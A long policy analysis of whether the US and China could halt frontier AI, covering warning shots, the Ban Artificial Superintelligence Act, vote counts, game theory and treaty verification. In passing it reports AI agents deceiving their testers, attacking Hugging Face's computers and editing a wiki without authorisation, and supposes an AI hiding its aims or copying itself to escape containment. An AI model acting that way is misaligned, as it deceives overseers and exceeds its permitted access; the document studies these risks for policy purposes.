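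Companies may become more secretive if every disclosure leads to calls for a ban. Some incidents came to light only because outsiders looked for them. Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But public pressure has also made companies more open. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the attack for six days, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

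The effect of alarm on governments depends partly on what they fear. Fear of losing control of AI gives them a reason to stop together, while fear of a rival's AI gives them a reason to hurry. The July attack could cause either reaction, because it showed that a company can lose control of its agents and that such agents can break into somebody else's computers. One reader of Krueger's essay thought politicians saw a choice between gambling on AI, which might bring them lasting power, and certain decline.

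Earlier alarms have started races. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the Manhattan Project followed. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States expanded its space and missile programmes. In both cases Americans were mainly afraid that an enemy would get ahead. An incident in which a Chinese system attacked American targets could easily have the same effect.

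Governments might also stop companies from developing advanced AI but let their own militaries continue. One of Katja Grace's readers worried that a pause would exempt the National Security Agency, which would then have the most advanced AI. Newspapers would call this a halt, but fewer people would know what was being built.

### The lockdowns of 2020

The pandemic shows how quickly a frightened society can adopt measures that had seemed out of the question. China locked down Wuhan on January 23, 2020, and Italy put its whole population under restrictions in early March. California ordered residents to stay at home on March 19, and most other states had followed by early April.

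In Britain, the milder policies lasted less than two weeks. On March 12 the government asked people with symptoms to isolate themselves for seven days. On March 16 it advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and on March 20 it ordered pubs and restaurants to close. Three days later it told people to stay at home. Krueger expects much the same to happen with AI. The public was also willing to accept restrictions. In a Pew survey that April, about two-thirds of Americans worried more that states would lift their restrictions too quickly than too slowly.

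But not all equally frightened countries chose lockdowns. Sweden relied largely on advice and milder restrictions in the spring of 2020, and South Korea controlled its first wave mainly through testing and contact tracing. Alarm made lockdowns possible but did not rule out other policies. AI also differs from the pandemic. So far, there has been no rising daily death count to show people that milder measures are failing, no country has been the first to halt AI, and governments cannot simply use existing public health powers. A halt may also need a rival's cooperation, which a lockdown did not.

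The backlash started early too. Protesters gathered at Michigan's capitol in mid-April 2020, and in May the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order by four votes to three. By September 2021, according to Kaiser Health News, at least 26 states had reacted to the restrictions by passing laws that permanently weakened public health powers, which made it legally harder to act again.

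The length of the COVID-19 restrictions probably contributed to the loss of public trust. On March 16, 2020, the White House announced "15 Days to Slow the Spread", and two weeks later it extended the guidelines to the end of April. A government that announced a short AI pause and kept extending it could lose public trust in the same way. It might do better to say at the start what would have to happen before the pause could end.

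### Campaigning now or waiting for a warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could change policy. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early writers on AI safety often assumed there would be no useful ones, since AI would go from seeming fine to catastrophe too quickly. The author thinks that assumption now looks less likely to hold, and that people should prepare for warning shots, especially ambiguous ones.

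The attack on Hugging Face was partly the result of a mistake in test design, since OpenAI had given agents impossible tasks and trained them to keep trying, but it was also an organised effort by AI systems to deceive the people testing them. Anthropic and Meta blamed misconfigured tests for their own incidents. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, raises the possibility that the leading companies have all crossed the same threshold of capability. Better test design might be enough if misconfiguration was the main cause, but not if the systems are becoming too capable to contain.

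The case for waiting is that events persuade people more easily than campaigners do. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had read about AI risk for years. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky frightened them in 2022, but its argument, though convincing, "didn't feel that real" until the July attack. A campaign that asks for a halt before such an event may spend years on people who aren't ready to listen. People who say "not yet" to a pause add that waiting would give researchers more advanced AI to study and avoid using up public goodwill too early.

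The case for campaigning now is that a warning may come too late or never come. A superintelligence that wanted to take control would have good reason to hide its intentions until it was sure of success. Krueger adds that if a rogue AI had already copied itself onto other computers, people would have to find or contain every copy to stop it from improving itself. By then, persuasive AI might also be producing most of the arguments against a halt.

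Preparation would make it more likely that a halt came in time after a warning. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a clear warning shot, and that it is equally likely to come at any point in the last two years before it is too late to act. If a halt takes 18 months to arrange, it would be in time only if the warning came in the first six months, which gives an overall chance of 15%. If campaigners had already done enough work to cut the delay to six months, the chance would be 45%. These numbers are invented, but a faster response would help whether warnings tend to come early or late. It would not help if no warning came, which is the best reason to seek a halt without waiting for one.

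Campaigners can also influence how people interpret an incident. If most people have never heard why AI might escape control, they will probably treat an attack like the one in July as a computer security problem. To some extent this happened in August, when more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. The call contained no binding commitments. The person who felt the risk "in my bones" after the attack already knew the arguments about extinction.

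Distinguishing the campaign for a halt from the halt itself resolves much of the disagreement. The worry about goodwill applies mainly to an actual pause that goes badly. Drafting an agreement, working out how to track chips and briefing legislators would be useful whether the halt came next year or after a disaster. One supporter of a moratorium, who had just spoken with congressional offices, thought many politicians already feared AI but needed to know that voters would back them. On this view, campaigners mainly have to make it politically safe for politicians to act on their existing fears, which doesn't require frightening the whole country.

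Campaigners still have to decide whether to call for a halt now. A loud campaign can make the idea familiar before a warning shot, but it can also make a halt look like one political group's cause. If Krueger is right about the narrow window, campaigners should ask for a halt, because regulation would soon look inadequate. If he is wrong, it might be better to seek regulation that includes the power to stop a company.

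### What would settle the question

The clearest confirmation of Krueger's view would be a sudden rise in alarm followed by a rapid change in what governments consider moderate. Suppose an AI system caused hundreds of deaths, and the share of voters who named AI as the country's most important problem rose from 5% to 40%. If Congress had refused even mandatory testing the year before but voted within six months to dismantle the most advanced chips, Krueger would have been right. If it banned large training runs but left the chips alone, he would have been right that people prefer a stop but wrong that they would also want the chips dismantled.

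The claim would fail if alarm rose just as far but milder rules satisfied people. For example, Congress might require safety tests and outside evaluators, and support for a halt might then stay flat or fall for several years while voters remained very worried about AI. That would mean alarmed voters could settle for regulation without going on to demand a halt. If alarm stayed low and governments did little, that would not refute him, since his claim is about what people do once they are alarmed.

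## The prospects for a pause or a ban in the United States

A bill before Congress would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day. It is very unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president unless he changes his mind or at least a quarter of Senate Republicans defy him.

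### What the bill would do

The pause would cover AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That threshold is ten times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, but it is still low. About 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do that much computation in a month, and outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice as much. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

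During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. The pause would begin immediately and end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This licensing system would replace the pause, but the ban on superintelligence would last until Congress repealed it.

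The length of the pause is uncertain because it depends on how quickly the government could set up the department. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after President Bush signed the law creating it in 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay far more than the government does. The president would also choose its secretary, with the Senate's approval. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by quickly filling the department with people who would write weak rules, and one who liked it could extend it by leaving jobs empty.

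The department could order developers to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets. Other offenders could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent other countries from building it.

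The bill is still in committee. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the session that starts in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

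Sanders made his case again in a Senate speech on December 2, where he called AI a "national emergency", though the phrase has no legal force when a senator uses it. He cited the public's votes against data centres, recent disruptions to air travel and banking, and the British prime minister's statement that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* quotes him as saying that AI might turn out well without safeguards, but that he "would be rather safe than sorry".

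He also pointed out that a health department would shut a restaurant whose food made customers sick. But inspectors usually close a restaurant after they find something wrong with it, whereas Sanders wants to stop companies from building systems that don't exist yet. Medicines are a better comparison, because a manufacturer must show that a new drug is safe before selling it.

### The difficulty of defining superintelligence

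The bill is hard to draft mainly because it has to define what companies may not build before anyone has built it. The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. In the summary they released on September 3, superintelligence was AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models arguably meet that definition. By September 23, the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

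The newer wording is narrower, but a regulator would still have to decide which domains count and which humans to compare the AI with. If the regulator listed 100 domains, and a model beat the average adult in 80 of them but the best specialist in only 30, the model would be a superintelligence by the first comparison but not by the second.

The bill also counts a system as superintelligent if it can destroy or disempower humanity. This criterion is closer to what people fear, but testing for it by letting a system try would be unsafe, and a system might hide what it can do.

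The bill also tries to catch dangerous systems earlier by banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Inspectors could test for some of these abilities, but existing systems may already have them. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive their testers in July. If any ability to deceive is enough, the ban could cover models that millions of people use, although Casar says he does not want to pause all AI. The department would have to decide what level of deception the ban covers.

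Supporters answer the drafting objection by saying that many laws depend on experts to interpret their terms, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an open letter on Resistbot, a site for writing to politicians, credits this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. American antitrust law does leave a key term to interpretation. It forbids monopolization without setting a numerical threshold, and courts have worked out the meaning case by case. But courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so a definition that can send someone to prison for 20 years needs to be clearer than most.

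The pause avoids this problem because developers can count operations, but its threshold might cover models that companies already give away. On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download and modify. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters (adjustable weights) for each token, or fragment of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so a model like Ergo would reach 10²⁵ operations at about 30 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025. The government could stop Amazon from modifying such a model, but it would struggle to stop everyone who had downloaded a copy.

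### What AI company leaders want instead

Sanders argues that letting companies build more advanced systems is irresponsible when their own leaders say they are losing control. Casar adds that other industries do not get to decide how much risk the public should bear. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now also want binding or shared rules, so they and the sponsors disagree mainly about whether the rules should stop development.

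In his essay of November 30, Amodei gives another reason for continuing to build AI, besides his three objections to a pause. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrict their systems, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and the right choices can make it very small. If he is right, a law about how companies build AI could remove much of the danger without stopping them. Sanders could reply that careful companies also lost control of their agents in 2026.

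Amodei outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on the pace of frontier AI, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

To estimate how much such a wait could slow a company down, suppose it produces a new model every four months and cannot start on the next one without the latest model's help. In two years it would build six models with no wait, about five with a 14-day wait, and three or four with a 90-day wait. In practice the company could keep working with its older models during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

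Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their proposal on the same day. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would require developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new level of capability. They want shared standards so that a careful company does not lose ground to a careless one. The plan assumes that companies will build superintelligence, which the Sanders bill forbids. But if no company could show that its safeguards were good enough, the plan would amount to a pause. Its strictness would depend mostly on who judged the evidence.

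Other leaders have said they would stop or slow down if everyone did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, an announcement by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office of an earlier bill against data centres, collects some of these statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A US law could bind all the American companies at once, which would meet part of Hassabis's condition. But Casar says some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

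### Trump and the White House accord

President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he regards it as a race. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, which the Sanders bill would introduce. In June he set up a voluntary process for developers to show their models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

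Trump relies instead on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei thinks it encourages other companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

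The accord could still make a later law easier to write, because auditors would learn what to look for and companies would get used to being audited. It could also make a law less likely, since a senator who wants to avoid a difficult vote can say that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

### Republican critics and state laws

Some Republicans are much more critical of the industry than Trump is. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would have to set up a programme within 90 days to test the most powerful systems, and developers who refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*, 2025). The threshold for these systems is 10²⁶ operations (ETO AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation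 Act of 2025*, 2025), ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill.

According to Congress Docket, the testing programme in Hawley's bill would include attempts to defeat a system's safeguards and would help Congress judge the risks of superintelligence and loss of human control. The bill would not itself halt AI development. Its minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which a leading AI company might pay rather than comply. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not advanced since.

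Other critics of AI offer less support for a pause or a ban. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attended a September conference on AI alongside Sanders and shares his opposition to data centres, but he has no vote in Congress. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that these guidelines would be voluntary. Also in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight.

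The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, has also declined to endorse the ban. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He would prefer an enforceable deal between Trump and President Xi of China.

States have gone further than Congress, but none has halted frontier development. California requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up another law, which calls for independent oversight of AI companies. A few days later Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, who like Newsom may run for president in 2028, announced a plan to regulate AI.

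A single state could not stop frontier AI, because companies could train their models elsewhere. California would have the best chance of making frontier AI difficult to develop, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

The clearest sign that Republicans in Congress will vote against the AI industry came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years. But a senator could have cast that vote to protect her state's powers without wanting any particular AI rule, let alone a halt.

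### Counting the votes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In January they will have 56 senators, counting the independents who sit with them, to the Republicans' 44, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Mary Peltola wins U.S. Senate race in Alaska* (2026). NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) reported the day after the election that NBC News projected Democrats would win at least 255 of the 435 House seats.

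To pass a bill when everyone votes, supporters need 218 House members and 51 senators, because the Republican vice president would break a Senate tie against them. But senators can block most bills with a filibuster, refusing to end debate unless 60 senators vote to end it. Sullivan noted in *Trump’s Republicans win control of US Senate, make gains in House* that Republicans faced the same hurdle after the 2024 election. Congress can override a presidential veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators.

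If every House Democrat supported a halt, overriding a veto would require at most 35 House Republicans, or about one in five. An override would be harder in the Senate, and every Democrat who votes no increases the number of Republicans needed.

| Democratic senators in favour | Republicans needed to end a filibuster | Republicans needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 4 of 44 | 11 of 44 |
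| 50 | 10 of 44 | 17 of 44 |
| 42 | 18 of 44 | 25 of 44 |
| 28 | 32 of 44 | 39 of 44 |

Known support is far below these numbers. Sanders is the bill's sponsor in the Senate. In the House, Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which had nearly 100 members before the election. Even if they all backed him, the bill would have less than half the votes it needs to pass the House, let alone override a veto. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda on their first day in control. But Democrats campaigned mainly on the cost of living and corruption. Several of their new senators come from conservative states such as Texas, Kansas and Alaska, where Mary Peltola won partly by distancing herself from the national party.

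The less a bill would restrain AI, the better its chance of passing. If all the Democrats supported Hawley's bill, he would need only three other Republicans to end a filibuster. The bill would then go to Trump, though, and its mandatory testing is close to the kind of rule he has rejected. He could sign the Stop Rogue AI Act without changing his policy, because its guidelines are voluntary.

Shortly before the election, Trump told an interviewer that he would "become Mr. Veto" in response to Democratic bills, although he added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. In his first term Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defence bill. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but this would not help them pass a halt while he was willing to veto it. Passing a halt with his signature would take seven fewer votes in the Senate and 72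 fewer in the House than overriding his veto.

Congress has some ways to put pressure on Trump. It must pass 12 spending bills a year to keep the government running, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), and members can try to attach other measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto. That might work for a duty to report incidents. It is hard to imagine it working for a halt, which would give both Trump and many Democrats a reason to reject the whole bill. Congress stopped the supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it, but it could not stop frontier AI that way.

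Democrats will gain more immediate power over congressional investigations. From January they will chair the committees that have been considering the Sanders bill, so they could hold hearings on it and make company leaders testify under oath about what their companies' AI agents did in 2026. Robert Garcia, the Democrat who expects to lead the House Oversight Committee, has so far promised mainly to investigate the Trump administration.

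### Industry money and the economy

In his December speech, Sanders asked Congress to resist "hundreds of millions of dollars" in campaign contributions and lobbying from technology companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. Sanders is an opponent of the companies, but his figure is plausible. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. The industry is divided, however. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. That money might help pass a law like the one Amodei describes, but it would not help pass a halt.

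Technology companies and their allies lost nearly all of the November votes on data centres, despite far outspending their opponents. But voters notice data centres and electricity bills, and very few will notice if a committee raises a training threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. Lobbyists may therefore have more influence over the details of an AI law than over whether Congress passes one. The effect of a bill like this depends on its definitions, so the details could decide whether it stops anything.

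The economy may be a bigger obstacle than lobbying. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly to build and equip data centres. That is just over 2% of American economic output, although some of the money goes to foreign suppliers and some would be spent without AI.

Companies would still need data centres to run their existing models, so a pause would end only part of this investment. If it cut the total by a third, the direct loss would be about $240 billion a year, or less than 1% of output. Output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007–2009. The loss could grow if share prices fell sharply and shareholders cut their spending. Investors have paid for future models as well as present ones, and nobody knows how much of the market's value depends on the future ones. A politician facing re-election would have good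 reason to worry about these losses even if she thought the country could afford them.

The longer investment in advanced AI continues, the more a halt would cost investors, suppliers and workers. This gives some support to the case for pausing early, and it means that a government that waits for a clear warning will face a more powerful industry when the warning comes.

### Campaigners and employees

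People who work at AI companies are probably the most persuasive supporters of the ban, because they have something to lose by speaking out. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Far more employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked only for preparations to slow down, so there is more support among employees for Amodei's position than for Sanders's.

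Supporters outside the companies can sign *Congress*, a petition for the bill from the environmental group Food & Water Watch. The open letter on Resistbot had 271 signatures. Polls show much broader support for a pause, but few of the people who want one seem to be asking their representatives for it yet.

Advocates hope to turn this passive support into votes in three steps. First, they tell the public that many experts, including some who build AI, think it could kill everyone. Then they brief lawmakers one at a time, since a member of Congress who has never heard the argument will not risk much for it. Finally, they try to create common knowledge, so that lawmakers know their colleagues want action and know that their colleagues know the same about them. Hearings, lists of sponsors and recorded votes can do this because everyone sees them, unlike private briefings.

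There is some evidence for the early steps. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefed members of Parliament individually, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. But signing a statement is much easier than voting for a costly law. In Washington, Sanders brought in experts to brief senators on September 16, 2026, and several possible presidential candidates published AI plans around the same time. It is unclear how much the briefings contributed to those plans, which came just after the attack on Hugging Face. The best known of the plans would regulate AI without halting it.

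The last step can be fast, as a fight over an unrelated subject shows. In 2025 Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, used a discharge petition to try to force the government to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Such a petition makes the House hold a vote once 218 members have signed. Trump opposed it for months, but the signatures were public, so everyone could see how close it was to 218. Soon after it reached that number, he told Republicans to vote for the release. The House passed the bill 427 to 1, and Trump signed it the day after the Senate agreed.

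So Trump will sometimes give way once he is sure to lose, and many Republicans will break with him once others do. But releasing the files had two advantages that a halt lacks. No industry stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars from it, and many of Trump's own voters had demanded it.

Sanders is one of the best-known politicians in the country, but he may not be the best person to win over Republicans. He presents the bill as a fight against "AI oligarchs", and in June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, so even a Republican who fears superintelligence might hesitate to join him. Because an override needs at least 11 Republican senators, one Republican senator as a sponsor could help the campaign more than another dozen progressives. The list of sponsors in January will show whether the summer's incidents and the election have persuaded any Republicans.

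### How likely a US halt is

Most public predictions are in words rather than numbers. The Associated Press gave the bill "long odds" on September 23, when Republicans still controlled Congress. The election has removed that obstacle, but NPR concluded on November 4 that almost any new law would still need Trump's support. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggested the bill could matter even if it failed, because it showed Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policies.

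By a rough estimate, the chance of a halt before Trump's term ends in January 2029 depends mostly on whether he comes to support one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he does, perhaps after a disaster, and a 50% chance that Congress would then pass a halt. That gives 5%. If he remains opposed, suppose Congress has a 1% chance of overriding him, which adds 0.9 percentage points and brings the total to about 6%. Doubling the chance of an override would raise the total to only about 7%, while doubling the chance that Trump changes his mind would raise it to about 11%. These inputs are guesses, but anyone who thinks a halt before 2029 is much more likely than this probably expects something to change Trump's mind.

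A president who wanted a halt might not have to wait for Congress. In 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models for several weeks. Stopping companies from training new models would be a much bigger step, and the companies could challenge it in court. The next president could also cancel an order more easily than a law.

If Trump does not change his mind, the first realistic opportunity comes in 2029, when there will be a new president and some new senators. A president who favoured a halt would still need 60 senators, or 50 willing to abolish the filibuster, since the new vice president could break a tie. Krueger gives the example of a 10% risk of extinction over ten years. If that risk is the same every year, waiting for the new president to take office means accepting about two percentage points of it.

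## Whether China and other countries would stop too

Many Americans who reject a halt say that China would continue anyway. The best version of this argument works even if the danger is real. If the United States stops and China does not, someone still builds the dangerous system, perhaps a few months later. Its builders would answer to a government that tolerates less criticism, and American companies could no longer set an example for them. The United States would also have no comparable AI to defend itself with. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making this last point in November, when he called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American labs "to continue at the frontier".

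This is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, agree that it has to cover every country, because otherwise only cautious countries would stop. But a joint halt would bind China too, so anyone who opposes it on these grounds must also show that China would refuse to join or would cheat.

### How far behind China is

The estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months dates from 2025. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. The table uses these figures to show how an American pause would affect the American lead if China kept working at the same pace.

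| China's lag at the start | After a 6-month US pause | After a 12-month US pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China 2 months ahead | China 8 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | China 6 months ahead |
| 7 months | US 1 month ahead | China 5 months ahead |
| 14 months | US 8 months ahead | US 2 months ahead |

A six-month pause would probably erase most of the United States' lead over China, and a year's pause would probably put China ahead. But China might take longer to catch up, because the lead is measured by how long ago American models could do what Chinese models do now. If American companies have recently been working twice as fast as Chinese ones, a Chinese company would need a year to match six months of American progress. Chinese developers can also learn from American models, which would no longer help once they caught up. On the other hand, a spy who stole the weights of the best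 American model could close the gap immediately.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That belief makes a halt harder to negotiate. If Chinese leaders thought they had no chance of winning, they might welcome an agreement that stopped the Americans as well.

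### Why each country might race

A simple game shows how two governments can both race even though both would do better if both stopped. Each government scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both stop, 2 if both race and 1 if it stops alone.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China stops, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Racing is better for the United States in either case, and the same is true for China. So both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop would not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

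But these scores leave out the risk that a race causes extinction. Suppose that risk is 10%, whether one country races or both do, and that extinction scores −16. Racing alone is then worth 90% of 4 plus 10% of −16, or 2. The other scores fall too, except the score for both countries stopping.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 3, 3 | −0.7, 2 |
| US races | 2, −0.7 | 0.2, 0.2 |

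Now if China stops, the United States does best by stopping too. Neither country gains by breaking a joint halt, so the halt is stable as long as each trusts the other to keep it. But if China races, the United States still does slightly better by racing. Two frightened governments could therefore keep racing because neither is confident the other will stop. With these scores, a government should stop if it thinks the other is more than about 47% likely to stop. If the risk of extinction were 20%, a 21% chance would be enough.

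If the risk is less than 5%, racing alone is worth more than 3 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A president who says the risk is 10% but makes decisions as if it were 1% would value racing alone at 3.8. He would be tempted to cheat, and a rival who understood this would be right not to trust him. If heads of government accept the risk without treating it as real, as Krueger thinks many people do, they could ruin an agreement that both sides say they want.

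A halt would require both the American and Chinese governments to fear advanced AI. If Chinese leaders put the risk at 1%, they would race whatever the United States did, and even a terrified American president would then do better to race. Talks in which the two governments share their evidence of danger could therefore make a halt more likely, even if they set no limits.

The result also depends on how bad each government thinks extinction would be compared with losing the race. If extinction scored −4 instead of −16, racing alone would score 3.2 at a 10% risk, which is still better than a joint halt. A leader who saw it that way could believe in the danger and choose to race anyway.

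These scores also assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the risk from 10% to more than 15%, perhaps because both would hurry and take less care, the United States would do better to stop even if China kept racing. Amodei thinks that having a careful company like Anthropic at the front instead lowers the overall risk, because competitors copy its safety practices. Much of the disagreement about stopping alone is over which effect is larger.

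### What inspectors would have to check

Supporters of a halt have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) begins with a declaration that nobody should create human-level AI until the international community is confident of controlling it. Much of the more recent draft by Scher and colleagues covers ways for countries that distrust each other to check what the others are doing, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked.

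The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other powerful countries could join later. Each could also use its own intelligence services to check on the other. Their inspectors would need to answer four questions.

| Question | How inspectors could find out | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the existing chips? | Sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections | Smuggled chips, especially in small numbers |
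| Where do new chips go? | Tracking chips from the factories that make them | A secret factory |
| What are the chips doing? | Inspectors with access to data centres | Forbidden work that looks like permitted work |
| What are researchers working on? | Interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers | Ideas that people develop in private |

New chips and large data centres are the easiest to check, because few companies can make the chips and a building full of them uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build some as they come to see AI as strategically important.

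Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, since each side would assume that the other was hiding some. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant devices that would let inspectors monitor how chips are used, but the methods are at an early stage, and owners of undiscovered chips could refuse to install the devices. Until these devices work, inspectors would need continuous access to data centres. That access might expose commercial or military secrets, which gives both governments a reason to refuse it.

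Research is the hardest to monitor, because a better training method can exist in someone's head. But Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, few enough for intelligence services to follow many of them. Inspectors could also allow only approved methods in the smaller training runs that remain legal. An unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be a sign of forbidden research.

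### How a compute limit weakens

The draft would let people keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored data centres. Running continuously at a typical efficiency, these chips would need about five years to reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations, but less than three weeks to reach 10²². Someone with a small, legal set of chips could therefore do a training run that required approval without asking for it.

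Better algorithms would make this problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, people would soon be able to match a forbidden training run on very little hardware.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
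| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
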